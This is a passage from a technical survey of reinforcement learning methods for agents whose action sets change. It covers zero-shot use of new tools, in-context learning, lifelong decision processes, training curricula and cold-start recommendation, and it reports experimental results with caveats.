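Another baseline was an ordinary policy with one output per training action. At test time, the researchers replaced its choice with the new action whose embedding was nearest. This policy did well on the training actions and poorly on the new ones, because actions with similar embeddings were not always equally useful for the task. Suppose the policy picks a ramp that tilts 10 degrees to the left, to send the ball left. The nearest new tool might be a ramp that tilts 5 degrees to the right. A conveyor belt running left would also send the ball left, but its embedding may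 be far from the ramp's because the two tools differ in other ways. A utility function can learn that the ball's direction matters most in this state.

Without the random selections, agents did better on the training actions and worse on new ones. Without the entropy bonus, the recommender settled on certain products, which widened the gap between familiar and new products. More training on old actions can also make an agent worse at using new ones. In some runs, performance on the validation actions fell while performance on the training actions was still rising.

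Engineers could retrain the agent on the new actions instead, but in one puzzle a conventional policy needed over 1 million steps to match the zero-shot result, or about 3 million if trained from scratch. When the researchers continued training the policy with the utility function on the new tools, it quickly reached the best performance, so its zero-shot choices were not optimal.

These comparisons leave out the original training, which ran for 60 million steps in the ball puzzles. If all those steps were necessary, the method would save steps over training from scratch only after about 20 changes of toolset. The method may have needed fewer, since the researchers chose a length that let every method finish learning. Step counts also leave out a benefit of zero-shot use, which is that the agent does not have to practise with new tools on the real task, where mistakes may have serious consequences.

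### How different were the new actions?

The new actions in these tests had a lot in common with the old ones. The ball obeyed the same physics, and every tool came with the same kind of recording. Tools belonged to classes such as ramps, fans and cannons, and the main tests mostly split each class at random by angle, so a policy that had to use a ramp at a new angle had already trained on ramps at other angles.

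The grid skills are even less new than they look, because in an open grid the 1,024 possible sequences of five moves lead to only 36 different places. Nearly every new skill therefore ends where some familiar skill does, although the path may differ.

In the recommendation task, the chance of a click depends on how well the product's vector matches the user's, plus a constant for each product that the agent cannot observe. The roughly 5,000 training products span all 16 dimensions of the vector space. By the span condition for linear rewards, the agent has enough data to work out how well any new product matches a user, and only the hidden constant remains unknown. When the researchers revealed the constant, every method did better on both old and new products.

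To measure the effect of novelty more directly, Jain and colleagues generated 7,566 tools, some only 3 degrees apart, and trained a policy on 762 of them. In three puzzles, they varied how much the test tools differed from the closest training tool, either in angle or in embedding distance. They also varied the share of available tools that were new. Performance fell gradually as any of these three measures increased. The encoder had trained on all 7,566 tools, so the decline came from how the policy handled unfamiliar embeddings.

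The test with mixed toolsets measured success, not which tools the policy picked, so it doesn't show whether the policy preferred new or familiar tools. As the share of new tools grew, success would fall if the policy used them badly, but also if it avoided them, because it would have fewer familiar tools to choose from.

The researchers also held back whole classes of tools. The policy trained on ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, and then had to use triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. It still had reasonable success in three puzzles, though the gap between training and test performance was larger than before. It may have helped that some of the held-back classes resemble the training classes. For example, a lever works much like a see-saw.

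In the same test with shapes, the policy trained on domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres, and did poorly with new classes such as cubes, cones and cylinders. Jain and colleagues suggest that this happened because it had trained on too few classes. The encoder still grouped the unseen shapes sensibly, so the problem was probably in the utility function, which had learned to use only some regions of the embedding space.

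### Fewer tests per action

With 1,024 recordings for each of 2,111 tools, the researchers need about 2.2 million recordings before they start training the policy. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) tried using five, seven or nine per tool. They say the 2020 work used 45, but that paper's appendix gives 1,024. Five recordings are about a tenth of the earlier number or about half a percent, depending on which figure is correct.

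Their encoder links recordings that look very similar and uses linked recordings to compute each other's embeddings. It is also trained to identify which tool each recording came from, so that the embeddings of different tools stay distinct.

The policy then trains on extra, synthetic embeddings. For each available tool $i$, the method picks another tool $j$ at random and mixes the two:

$$\mu_{\text{syn}} = \lambda\mu_i + (1-\lambda)\mu_j$$

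Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the centres of the two tools' embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing tool $i$ depends on the scores of both its own embedding and the synthetic one.

Alchihabi and colleagues say that the synthetic embeddings encourage exploration and reduce overfitting. Because $\lambda$ is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, half of the synthetic embeddings for tool $i$ are centred closer to tool $j$. Choosing one still places tool $i$ in the puzzle, so the embeddings do not accurately describe tools between two real ones. The mixing probably works as noise that keeps the policy from relying on the exact embeddings of the training tools.

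The table shows how often the ball reached its goal in three puzzles with new tools, averaged over three training runs:

| Puzzle | 2020 method with 5, 7 and 9 recordings | 2025 method with 5, 7 and 9 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 3%, 3%, 5% | 23%, 20%, 21% |
| Navigate | 2%, 1%, 0% | 13%, 11%, 16% |
| Obstacle | 0%, 1%, 0% | 0%, 7%, 8% |

The 2025 method did much better but still failed more than three-quarters of the time. Going from five to nine recordings did not help it in the Push puzzle, so something else may have limited it there. The tests did not include the method with a full set of recordings, so it is unclear how much performance it loses by using so few.

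Most of the gain came from the synthetic embeddings. In the Push puzzle with five recordings, removing them cut the success rate from 23% to 7%. Removing the training objective that pulls similar recordings together cut it only to 21%, and removing the one that identifies tools cut it to 19%.

The older method also did badly on the training tools in this test. Its policies settled on poor solutions or became unstable during training. The 2025 method's advantage therefore comes partly from learning the puzzle at all, and only partly from handling new tools better.

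### Actions that depend on one another

A test ball meets one tool at a time, so the recordings don't show how two tools work together. The 2020 policy has the same limitation because it scores each tool separately. In *Know Your Action Set*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2022) give the example of hanging a picture, where a nail is useful only if a hammer is also available, and otherwise an adhesive hook is better.

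Suppose the 2020 policy scores the hook at 2 and the nail at 1. The softmax makes the hook $e^{2-1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the nail. Adding a hammer with a score of 0 lowers the hook's probability from 0.73 to 0.67 and the nail's from 0.27 to 0.24, but the hook is still 2.7 times as likely as the nail. Under this policy, a new action can lower the probabilities of the existing actions but cannot change their ratios.

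The 2022 policy uses a *graph attention network*, which updates each action's embedding with information from the other available actions. The network learns how much weight to give each of them, depending on the state. The utility function then scores an action from its updated embedding, the state and an average of all the updated embeddings, so adding a hammer can now raise the nail's score.

In one test, the agent crosses a grid with two rivers of lava. It always has five basic skills, and it gets two more at random from a set of four. Two of those four can dig through lava of one colour. The agent dies unless it digs immediately after stepping into the lava, so it has to consider its available skills before it steps in. The 2020 policy always took the long way round, even when it had the right skill. The 2022 policy took the shortcut. All of these skills were available in training, so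 the result shows that information about which skills are available is useful, but not that the policy can use new actions.

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues tested new actions in the ball puzzles, after changing the rules so that a cannon works only if it touches fire and other tools need their own activators. The 2022 policy did better with unseen tools than the 2020 policy. It also did 30–50% better than versions that received only a summary of the available actions and scored each one from its original embedding. In recommendation tasks, where the agent had to build a list of items that went well together, the gain over those versions was only 5–20%. One of these tasks used real data, with 57 items in training and 58 in the test, and 30 items appeared in both.

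The activators had arbitrary codes instead of embeddings based on tests, so the policy could not tell from a new activator's code which tools the activator works with. It could still learn that a new cannon needs fire, because the new cannon resembles old cannons.

When scores depend on the whole set, a misleading embedding for one new tool can affect the scores of familiar tools, which would not happen with the 2020 policy. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* also makes the policy depend on the available actions. It sets the starting weights of a new action so that the language model is about as likely to choose the action as to write its description.

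### Learning what an action does by trying it

An agent can also work out a new action's effect from its own recent experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on logs of other agents improving over many attempts. The transformer learns to predict each agent's next action. On a new task, it receives a record of its own attempts as input, and its choices improve as the record grows, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context* learning.

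The original version has one output per action, so it cannot take a larger action set without retraining. It also did much worse when Sinii and colleagues shuffled the order of its actions or replaced them with new ones. Training it on shuffled actions did not help.

Their own version gives every action a new random vector at each training step. The input starts with the vectors of all available actions, followed by the record of what the agent did and what happened. Because the vectors are random, they contain no information about the actions, so the network has to infer what each action does from the record.

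The network outputs a vector. Each action's score is the *dot product* of this vector and the action's own vector, which is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose three buttons have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the agent has earned nothing from pressing the first and 1 from pressing the second. If the network outputs (0, 3, 1), the buttons score 0, 3 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The agent will usually press the second button again, but it is more likely to try the third than to return to the first.

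Sinii and colleagues first tested this on bandit problems, in which each option had an unknown chance of a reward. They trained the network on problems with 4 to 20 options. Without retraining, it performed about as well on 50 options as Thompson sampling, the standard method that had produced its training logs. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The tests lasted 300 steps, an average of six tries for each of the 50 options.

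With large action sets, the network needed the list of available actions at the start. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling, it scored 1.02 with 50 actions, but 0.55 when the researchers left out the list. Its performance fell to 0.52 when the random vectors were not at right angles to each other, because raising the score of one action then also affected others. The number of dimensions in the vectors therefore limits the number of actions, since a space has only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions.

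Another test used a dark grid in which the agent sees its own position but not the goal. Each action is a sequence of three steps, and each step either moves the agent in one of four directions or leaves it in place, which gives 125 actions. The network trained on 50 of them. It did about as well with the other 75, and with all 125, as with the training actions.

Different sequences can lead to the same place, as with the skills in the 2020 grid, so Sinii and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained the network on actions that move the agent zero, one or three cells and tested it on actions that move it two. Performance dropped slightly but stayed far above random choice. Similarity between old and new actions matters less in this design because the agent learns where each new action leads by trying it.

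*Vintix II* (2026) trains a single agent on a wider range of tasks than earlier in-context agents, including robot control, driving and building ventilation. It reports much better results on unseen tasks than those agents, but its tests vary the task instead of adding actions to a familiar one.

Sinii and colleagues warn that their agent might perform harmful actions before learning that they are inappropriate, because it learns about actions by trying them. The 2020 policy can avoid a harmful tool from the start if the recordings reveal the harm. Someone must make those recordings first, but can do so in a safe place.

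Because the vectors are random, an old action also has no advantage over a new one at the start of a task. The network's weights contain nothing about either, so the agent has to try both. An old action may have an advantage if the new one is added partway through the task. Sinii and colleagues kept the action set fixed during each test, but they trained the network on logs of agents that explore early and then settle on what works. The network may follow the same pattern and stay with an action that has already worked instead of trying the new one.

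## What happens when the action set grows while the agent is still learning?

An agent that is still training when a new action arrives can correct a bad initial score by trying the action and learning from the reward. But the initial score also affects how often the agent tries the action. If the score is too low, the agent may leave a good action unused for the rest of training. If the score is too high, or many actions are added at once, the agent can perform worse until it learns when to use the new actions.

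Some new actions come from outside, as when a shop starts selling a new kettle. In other cases, an engineer has all the actions from the start but releases them in stages because agents learn more easily with a small action set.

### A decision problem with a growing action set

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Chandak and colleagues (2020) extend it to a *lifelong Markov decision process*, which begins with no actions. Before each episode, a new batch of actions may arrive, with a probability that can vary over time. Old actions remain available, and their effects stay the same.

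Every action, including those not yet added, has a position in an underlying space. A tutorial video's position might reflect its topic, difficulty and length. The agent receives only a list of labels, so it has to learn from experience which actions are similar.

If new actions could do anything at all, experience with the old ones would be useless. The model therefore assumes that actions close together have similar effects:

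$$\|P(\cdot \mid s,e_i)-P(\cdot \mid s,e_j)\|_1 \le \rho\,\|e_i-e_j\|_1$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the positions of two actions, $P(\cdot \mid s,e)$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $\rho$ is a constant. The left-hand side adds up the differences in probability over all next states. With $\rho = 1$, two actions at a distance of 0.1 can differ by at most 0.1 in total. For example, one might lead to a state with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.55, with an opposite difference of 0.05 across the other next states. Rewards in this model depend only on the state, so two actions can differ in value only if their next-state probabilities differ.

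### How much can missing actions cost?

Chandak and colleagues compare two ideal policies. One, $\mu^*$, makes the best use of every action that could ever exist. The other, $\pi_k^*$, makes the best use of the actions available after the $k$-th addition. Their theorem limits how much more the first can earn from the starting state $s_0$:

$$v^{\mu^*}(s_0) - v^{\pi_k^*}(s_0) \le \frac{\gamma\,\rho\,\epsilon_k\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

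$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and the gap $\epsilon_k$ is the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper defines the gap using only distances between available actions, but the theorem needs the broader definition given here. Under the paper's definition, a set of two nearly identical available actions would have a tiny gap even if the best action were far from both.

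Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\rho = 1$, the gap is 0.1 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so returns lie between −10 and 10. An agent that lacks the ideal action can take the nearest available one, which shifts the probabilities of the next states by at most 0.1 in total. That changes the expected value of the next state by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, or 0.9 after discounting. The agent may lose this much at every step, for a discounted total of at most 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

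The two policies' returns can never differ by more than 20, so a bound of 9 is not very informative. A gap of 0.01 gives a useful bound of 0.9, but a gap above about 0.22 gives a bound over 20, which rules nothing out. The bound gets looser when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a gap of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, while returns lie between −100 and 100.

As more actions arrive, the gap shrinks towards zero, provided that new actions can come from any part of the space. The best achievable return then levels off, so an agent eventually loses little by keeping its old policy. Chandak and colleagues take this as a reason to build on the old policy instead of starting again after each addition. However, the theorem concerns the best possible policy for each action set and does not guarantee that a learning agent will find it.

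### Placing the new actions before changing the policy

Their algorithm has the same two parts as their 2019 method for learning action embeddings: a policy that chooses a point in the embedding space and a decoder network that converts the point into an available action. When new actions arrive, only the decoder needs new weights.

The algorithm then works in two phases. In the adaptation phase, it updates the decoder on recorded steps that include the new actions. In the improvement phase, it freezes the decoder and trains the policy on rewards. This division makes sense because recognizing which action caused a change usually takes much less data than learning which actions lead to reward.

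Without the adaptation phase, the decoder's untrained weights could make the agent choose the wrong action even if the policy had not changed. Suppose a tutorial recommender's policy outputs a point that the decoder used to turn into a lesson on cropping photographs. If the decoder's new weights happen to score a new lesson on sound editing higher at that point, the recommender will start showing sound lessons to people who want to crop photographs.

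An imperfect decoder also loosens the bound, which becomes $\gamma(\rho\epsilon_k + \delta_k)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The extra term $\delta_k$ measures how far the decoded action's effects can differ from those of the intended one. In the example above, a $\delta_k$ of 0.1 doubles the bound from 9 to 18.

Chandak and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze with 256 movements of different directions and lengths, a simulated recommender of 1,498 tutorials, and a simulated recommender of 1,843 software tools. They randomly divided each action set into five equal batches and released the batches one at a time. They compared their method with a policy that relearned from scratch after every addition and with one that kept its weights and added outputs for the new actions.

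The better of the method's two versions did almost twice as well as either alternative on all three tasks. The policy with added outputs kept its old skills but gained little from the new actions. In the maze, where the only large reward came from reaching the goal, it failed completely in some of the ten trials.

The new method was already ahead before any actions were added, so part of its advantage is unrelated to growth. The random batches also made the problem easier than it might be in practice. Each batch was sampled from the same set, so a new movement in the maze would usually have been very similar to an old one.

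### Why an agent may ignore a new action or overuse it

Experiments with a simpler kind of agent, which stores a separate value for every action in every state, help explain why added outputs brought so little benefit. De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, trained such agents to cross a 9×9 grid to a goal worth 100 points. After 300 episodes, the researchers added a jump action with a starting value of zero in every state and gave the agents 100 more episodes to learn to use it.

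A standard agent takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally chooses at random, less often as training proceeds. Suppose that in some state a familiar move is worth 80 and jumping would be worth 90. The standard agent in this test moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, so its estimate for jumping would rise from 0 to 9 after one try and about 17 after two, and would take 21 tries to exceed 80. If the agent chose at random 1% of the time among five actions, it would try jumping about once in 500 visits to that state and need over 10,000 visits to discover that jumping was better.

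In the experiment, the standard agents stuck to their old route. De la Rosa and colleagues' method, MORPHIN, returns the agent to fully random choices when the action set grows, then gradually reduces the randomness. It also learns faster when a result differs a lot from the estimate. If it moved estimates halfway towards each result, four tries would be enough in the example. MORPHIN's agents learned to jump, though the evidence is a map of the learned values rather than a measured gain in return.

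MORPHIN also monitors the return for sudden changes and resets exploration when it detects one. This test would not help when the agent ignores a new action, because ignoring it leaves the return unchanged. Adding an action therefore has to trigger the reset itself. The test can also miss changes in the environment. In a traffic-light simulation, it detected an increase in traffic but not a later decrease, because the new rewards were within the range the agent had already seen.

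Zero was a low starting value in the grid because the goal was worth 100. In a task where each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, familiar actions have values around −10. A new action with a value of 0 would look better than any of them, and the agent would take it in every state until bad results had lowered its value there. The same starting value can therefore make one agent ignore an action and another overuse it.

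When many actions are added, a softmax policy can lose performance and still try each new action too rarely to learn its value. Suppose a trained recommender gives its favourite tutorial a score of 6 and scores the other old ones so low that their probabilities are negligible. An engineer then adds 300 tutorials that score 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403$, the favourite's probability falls from nearly 1 to 403/703, or 0.57. The new tutorials together take the remaining 0.43, so performance probably drops. Yet the recommender shows each new tutorial only about once in 700 steps, so it has little chance to learn which ones are good. If most of them are worse than the favourite, training may also suppress the few good ones through shared features, as it can with invalid actions when there is no mask.

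More exploration helps the agent learn about the new actions, but it temporarily lowers performance. Random choices are harmless in a simulator, but a shop that showed customers random products whenever its stock changed would lose sales.

### Adding actions to a partly trained network

Engineers can also try to keep the policy almost unchanged when they add actions, and let training introduce the new actions gradually. OpenAI took this general approach with OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes a single ten-month training run during which the developers changed the network, new versions of the game came out, and the agent gained new observations and actions. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the developers converted the partly trained network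 into a new one and continued training. They called this *surgery* and did it more than twenty times.

The new network was meant to give each action the same probability as the old network did in every situation. Engineers can sometimes achieve this exactly, for instance when they enlarge a layer or add an observation. But they can't when they add an action that a softmax policy is going to try, because any probability the new action receives has to come from the others.

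The engineer can make the disturbance very small, but then the agent rarely tries the new action. If the can-collecting robot, whose actions score 2, 1 and 0, gains an action that scores −5, it would choose that action with a probability of about 0.0006, or about once in 1,650 steps. An agent can still learn about such a rare action if it trains on enough steps. OpenAI Five learned from batches of up to 2.9 million steps, so an action with that probability would have come up about 1,800 times in the largest batches.

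Berner and colleagues report that surgery let training continue without a loss of performance, although many attempts failed. This result covers all the kinds of change together, so it does not directly test how well the agent learned to use added actions.

### When actions disappear as well

Real action sets also shrink, as when a shop stops selling a product or a robot loses a finger. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their decoder could replace a missing action with the available one whose effect is most similar, but they did not test this. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that both Chandak and colleagues' work and a 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues on exploration with growing action sets considered only added actions.

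Their own method also separates the policy from a decoder. Each time the action set changes, the agent first explores at random and uses the recorded steps to update the decoder, then trains the policy on rewards. The method adds outputs for new actions and masks the outputs of removed ones. It penalizes changes to the decoder weights that mattered most for earlier action sets, to reduce *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills when a network learns something new.

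They tested it in a small grid world with sets of three, five and seven actions. Agents trained for three million steps on each set, in growing or shrinking order. At the end, the researchers averaged their return over all three sets, with these results over ten runs:

| Method | Growing set | Shrinking set |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary continued training | 0.86 | 0.52 |
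| Learning a separate mask over the network's weights for each set | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Replaying old experience | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Access to all the action sets throughout | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Adding actions did little harm to an agent that simply kept training. Removing them was much worse, probably because an agent that finished training with three actions was also tested with all seven, including some that had been unavailable for up to six million steps. Ordinary training during the later stages did not reward the agent for keeping its skill with those actions.

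The other methods had an advantage because their networks included the largest action set from the start, while Pan and colleagues' method added outputs as needed. But random exploration can quickly try every action when there are only seven, whereas it would take far longer with the 1,843 software tools.

The method also outscored the other methods in two video games with shrinking action sets, but it scored far below an agent with access to all the sets. In Bigfish, it scored 10.0, compared with 3.0 for the next-best method and 24.8 for the agent with full access. In Atlantis, where the sets had only two to four actions, it scored about 33,000, compared with 20,000 for the next-best method and 297,000 for the agent with full access.

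### Growing the action set on purpose

Pan and colleagues suggest that a growing action set may help because the agent starts with an easier problem. Some researchers deliberately train agents this way, as a form of *curriculum learning*, in which training progresses from easy problems to hard ones.

*Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) first tests a growing action set on two classic control problems, including driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost a point if it took more than 500 steps, and was penalized more for stronger pushes. With only full-strength pushes, the agent found the goal but wasted effort. When it trained with a finer choice of pushes from the start, it almost never reached the goal and learned to save effort instead. An agent that started with full-strength pushes and gained weaker ones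 during training learned to reach the goal more slowly but with less effort.

One method trains a separate value function for each size of action set. Experience gathered with a small set can also train the value functions for larger sets, because the larger sets include all of its actions. The agent can therefore explore with a few actions while learning the values it will use later.

The small action set also provides a lower bound, because adding actions cannot reduce the best possible return. Suppose the next state's value estimate is 10 for the small set but, early in training, only 4 for the large set. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning on the large set would use 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 as the future part of its target. Applying the lower bound raises this to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

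Farquhar and colleagues expected the floor to speed up learning. It did not, though it slightly improved final performance. Learning may not have sped up because taking the maximum over more estimates makes overestimation worse. The floor holds for true values, but an agent has only estimates, and if the small-set estimate is too high, the floor passes the error on to the larger set.

Another use of the smaller set's values turned out to be essential. Each new action has a *parent* in the smaller set, such as the full push that a new half push resembles. The method computes the new action's value from its parent's:

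$$\hat{Q}_{\text{large}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}_{\text{small}}(s,\text{parent}(a)) + \Delta(s,a)$$

The learned correction $\Delta$ starts out small. If a full push to the right is worth 0.6 in some state and a full push to the left is worth 0.1, a half push to the right starts near 0.6 and a half push to the left near 0.1. The agent is then likely to try the half push to the right soon and has little reason to try the other. Starting both at zero would have put them below the old actions.

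One study expanded the action set during training in StarCraft battles with 50 to 100 units on each side. At first, every unit received the same command. Later the method divided the army into two groups and then four, according to where the units stood, and gave each group its own command. This agent beat agents that trained from the start with a single group or with up to four. A version that scored the commands at each level separately, instead of building on the scores from the previous level, did far worse. Going beyond four groups slightly reduced the final performance, perhaps because the groups became too small for the network to tell apart.

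Each new action needs a parent, a familiar action similar enough to be a good guide to it. Someone must choose that parent, which is easy for pushes of different strengths but harder for a new kind of product.

### Mixing a small policy with a large one

A change from a small set to a large one can also be gradual. Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018), in *Mix & Match*, trained agents in a three-dimensional video game to choose among 756 combinations of movements, with help from a simpler policy that used only nine of them. The agent acts on a mixture of the two:

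$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{small}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{large}}(a \mid s)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ starts near 0. If it is 0.05 and the large policy gives a new action a probability of 0.1, the agent takes that action 0.5% of the time. The designers trained ten agents at once instead of fixing a schedule for $\alpha$. Agents that did badly copied better ones and made small random changes to $\alpha$ and other settings. If relying more on the large policy improved the return, $\alpha$ tended to rise.

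Mixing does not teach the large policy what the small one has learned, so a second training signal penalizes the large policy for differing from the small one. This penalty is weighted by $1-\alpha$, and before weighting it is zero only when the two policies' action probabilities match. If the large policy gave half its probability to the nine familiar actions, in the right proportions, and the rest to the other 747, the penalty before weighting would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because removing the penalty would require giving the new actions no probability, it discourages them early in training, and this pressure disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

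Czarnecki and colleagues tried removing the part of the penalty that applied to new actions, but this worked no better and sometimes worse. One reason may be that the large policy chose the parts of each action, such as moving and turning, separately. It could therefore combine what it learned about each part from the nine familiar actions in new ways. They suggest that removing the penalty on new actions might be more useful for a policy that doesn't choose the parts separately.

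Agents with nine actions learned quickly but levelled off at a lower score than agents with 756. The mixed agent also learned quickly, and it finished with a higher score than the agents that had used all 756 from the start. In the run the paper shows, $\alpha$ rose to 1 early in training, and the agent's choices became more varied as it started using the new actions.

Farquhar and colleagues adapted this method to their StarCraft battles to compare it with their own. In the easiest battle it learned faster than theirs, though both levelled off at the same score, but it did worse in the other four battles. They left out the population of agents that adjusts $\alpha$, so they did not test the complete method.

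### A curriculum that hurt one network and helped another

Adding actions gradually can also slow learning. In *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation*, Küble, Hüller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to explore a home and record the objects in it within 40 steps. Each action combined a turn and a distance. A curriculum unmasked 16 actions at first, then expanded the set to 48, 160 and finally all 504. It moved to the next stage when performance stopped improving or the current stage had lasted too long. To keep the agent from ignoring the new actions, the curriculum doubled the reward bonus for varied choices after each expansion, then gradually returned it to normal.

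They tested the curriculum on a network with one output per action and on a *factorised* network, which chooses the turn and the distance with separate sets of outputs. The table shows the results on unseen floor plans, averaged over five training runs, for the versions that also received depth images:

| Network | Objects found | Moves without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One output per action, all 504 actions from the start | 92% | 42% |
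| One output per action, with the curriculum | 86% | 30% |
| Factorised, all 504 actions from the start | 91% | 56% |
| Factorised, with the curriculum | 93% | 58% |

The final stage raises the number of actions from 160 to 504, so the network with one output per action has to learn 344 new outputs. The factorised network gains only 16 new turns and one new distance. It can also combine a new turn with distances it has already learned, whereas the other network has to learn each combination separately.

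The curriculum also left agents less time to learn to use the full action set. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, and under the rules for moving between stages, agents got the full set between rounds 150 and 750. Agents without the curriculum had it for all 1,000 rounds. The network with one output per action learned slowly and was still improving at the end, so the delay probably hurt it most.

The researchers chose the learning settings in trials without the curriculum, which may have further disadvantaged the curriculum. The differences in objects found are also small compared with the variation between results.

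Küble and colleagues regard safety as the curriculum's main benefit for the factorised network. With the curriculum, the network collided less often early in training, probably because the first stage allowed moves of only 0.3 metres instead of up to 2 metres. At the end of training, the gain on unseen floor plans was only one or two percentage points.

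## How do recommender systems value items that have just been added?

Online shops and media platforms constantly add actions. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and a new track reaches Spotify every 1.4 seconds, according to *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). MORPHIN returns to fully random choices after each addition, but a platform can't do this because users would then see mostly items that don't interest them.

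In a recommender, the state describes the user, the actions are the items, and the reward might be a click, a purchase or time spent watching. Many systems treat each visit as a separate one-step problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems at Adobe that instead try to maximize the total number of recommendations a user accepts over many visits.

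Large platforms choose recommendations in stages. On the short-video platform studied in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang et al., 2023), several retrieval models select hundreds of videos from billions. A ranking network then scores these candidates, and a last stage assembles the page. If no retrieval model selects a new video, the ranking network never scores it.

### Why an unseen item stays unseen

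Many recommenders learn a vector for each user and each item from past clicks, and score an item by the dot product of the two. A new item has no clicks, so its vector is still at its starting value. According to Wang and colleagues, the first few clicks may not help much, because a model trained mostly on popular items tends to ignore them as noise.

A recommender system that underestimates a new item may never show it, much as an agent may ignore a new action whose score starts too low. Suppose a shop knows that its best kettle sells to 5% of the people who see it. A new kettle would sell to 8%, but the shop's network estimates 2%. If the shop always shows the kettle with the highest estimate, it never shows the new one and never collects the sales data that would correct the estimate.

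Su and colleagues call this a closed feedback loop. Unlike an agent that learns offline, the system could gather the missing data at any time, but only by showing items that it predicts will do worse.

### Content features and content-based identifiers

A system can score a new item more sensibly by using *content features*, such as the item's text, images or category. Wang and colleagues use a *two-tower* model, in which one network turns the user's history into a vector and another does the same for the item's features. Like other networks that take a description of the action as input, it can score a new item immediately.

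*Keeping the Index Open* (2026) tested how well a recommender can rank new items from their content alone. It removed every interaction with 742 of 3,706 items from the training data and combined a content model with a conventional one, which contributed nothing to the removed items' scores. The combined system scored 0.172 on the paper's ranking measure for the removed items and 0.276 for the familiar ones. Each group was ranked separately, so the 0.172 measures how well the system chose among new items, not whether it would ever place a new item above a familiar one.

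Recent systems often replace arbitrary item numbers with *semantic IDs*, short sequences of codes computed from an item's content. A kettle's ID might be 12-7-31, where 12 means kitchen goods, 7 means kettles and 31 means a particular style. In practice, a trained network produces the codes, and they need not have such clear meanings. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that using these codes as inputs to ranking models improved results for new items at Google, Kuaishou and Meta.

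Other systems generate the ID of the next item one code at a time, much as a language model writes tokens. In principle, such a system can recommend a new item by combining familiar codes. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, tested this by training on earlier interactions and testing on later ones. They also tried a version that keeps the part of the network that reads the user's history but scores candidate items directly. The table shows how often the top 20 suggestions included a correct item:

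| Dataset | Share of test targets that were new | Generating, familiar items | Generating, new items | Scoring, familiar items | Scoring, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 95% | 1.3% | 0.02% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Amazon sports products | 95% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Weibo, daily life | 25% | 75.9% | 0.3% | 32.6% | 0.75% |
| Weibo, technology | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

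The generating system never reached a new item if one of the item's codes was absent from training. In the sports data, about 40% of the new items consisted entirely of codes seen in training, but the system almost never found these either. Recall was higher, at about 1%, for items whose first three codes had appeared together in training, but only 0.2% of the new items met that condition.

To find out where generation failed, Peng and colleagues gave the system the correct first two codes. On the daily-life data, it then completed the ID correctly 75% of the time for familiar items and 1.5% of the time for new ones. It could often identify the right kind of item but not produce the new item's exact ID. One likely reason is that training rewards the network for predicting existing items' codes after each prefix, which lowers the probability of every other code in that position, including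 the one a new item needs.

Scoring candidate items reached more new items on all four datasets, but it did much worse on familiar items in the Weibo data. The best result for new items was still below 3%.

*Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (2026) tested a new way of building content-based IDs on about 5% of Kuaishou's shopping traffic, more than 20 million users, for five days. Completed orders rose by 6.42% for videos with fewer than 100 views in their first 48 hours and by 4.69% for those with fewer than 600. The test compared the new method with another way of building content-based IDs, so it doesn't measure the gain over arbitrary item numbers.

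### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

Before a shop changes its recommender, it may want to estimate from its logs how well the change would work. The standard method, *off-policy estimation*, gives more weight to logged choices that the proposed policy would make more often than the old system did:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

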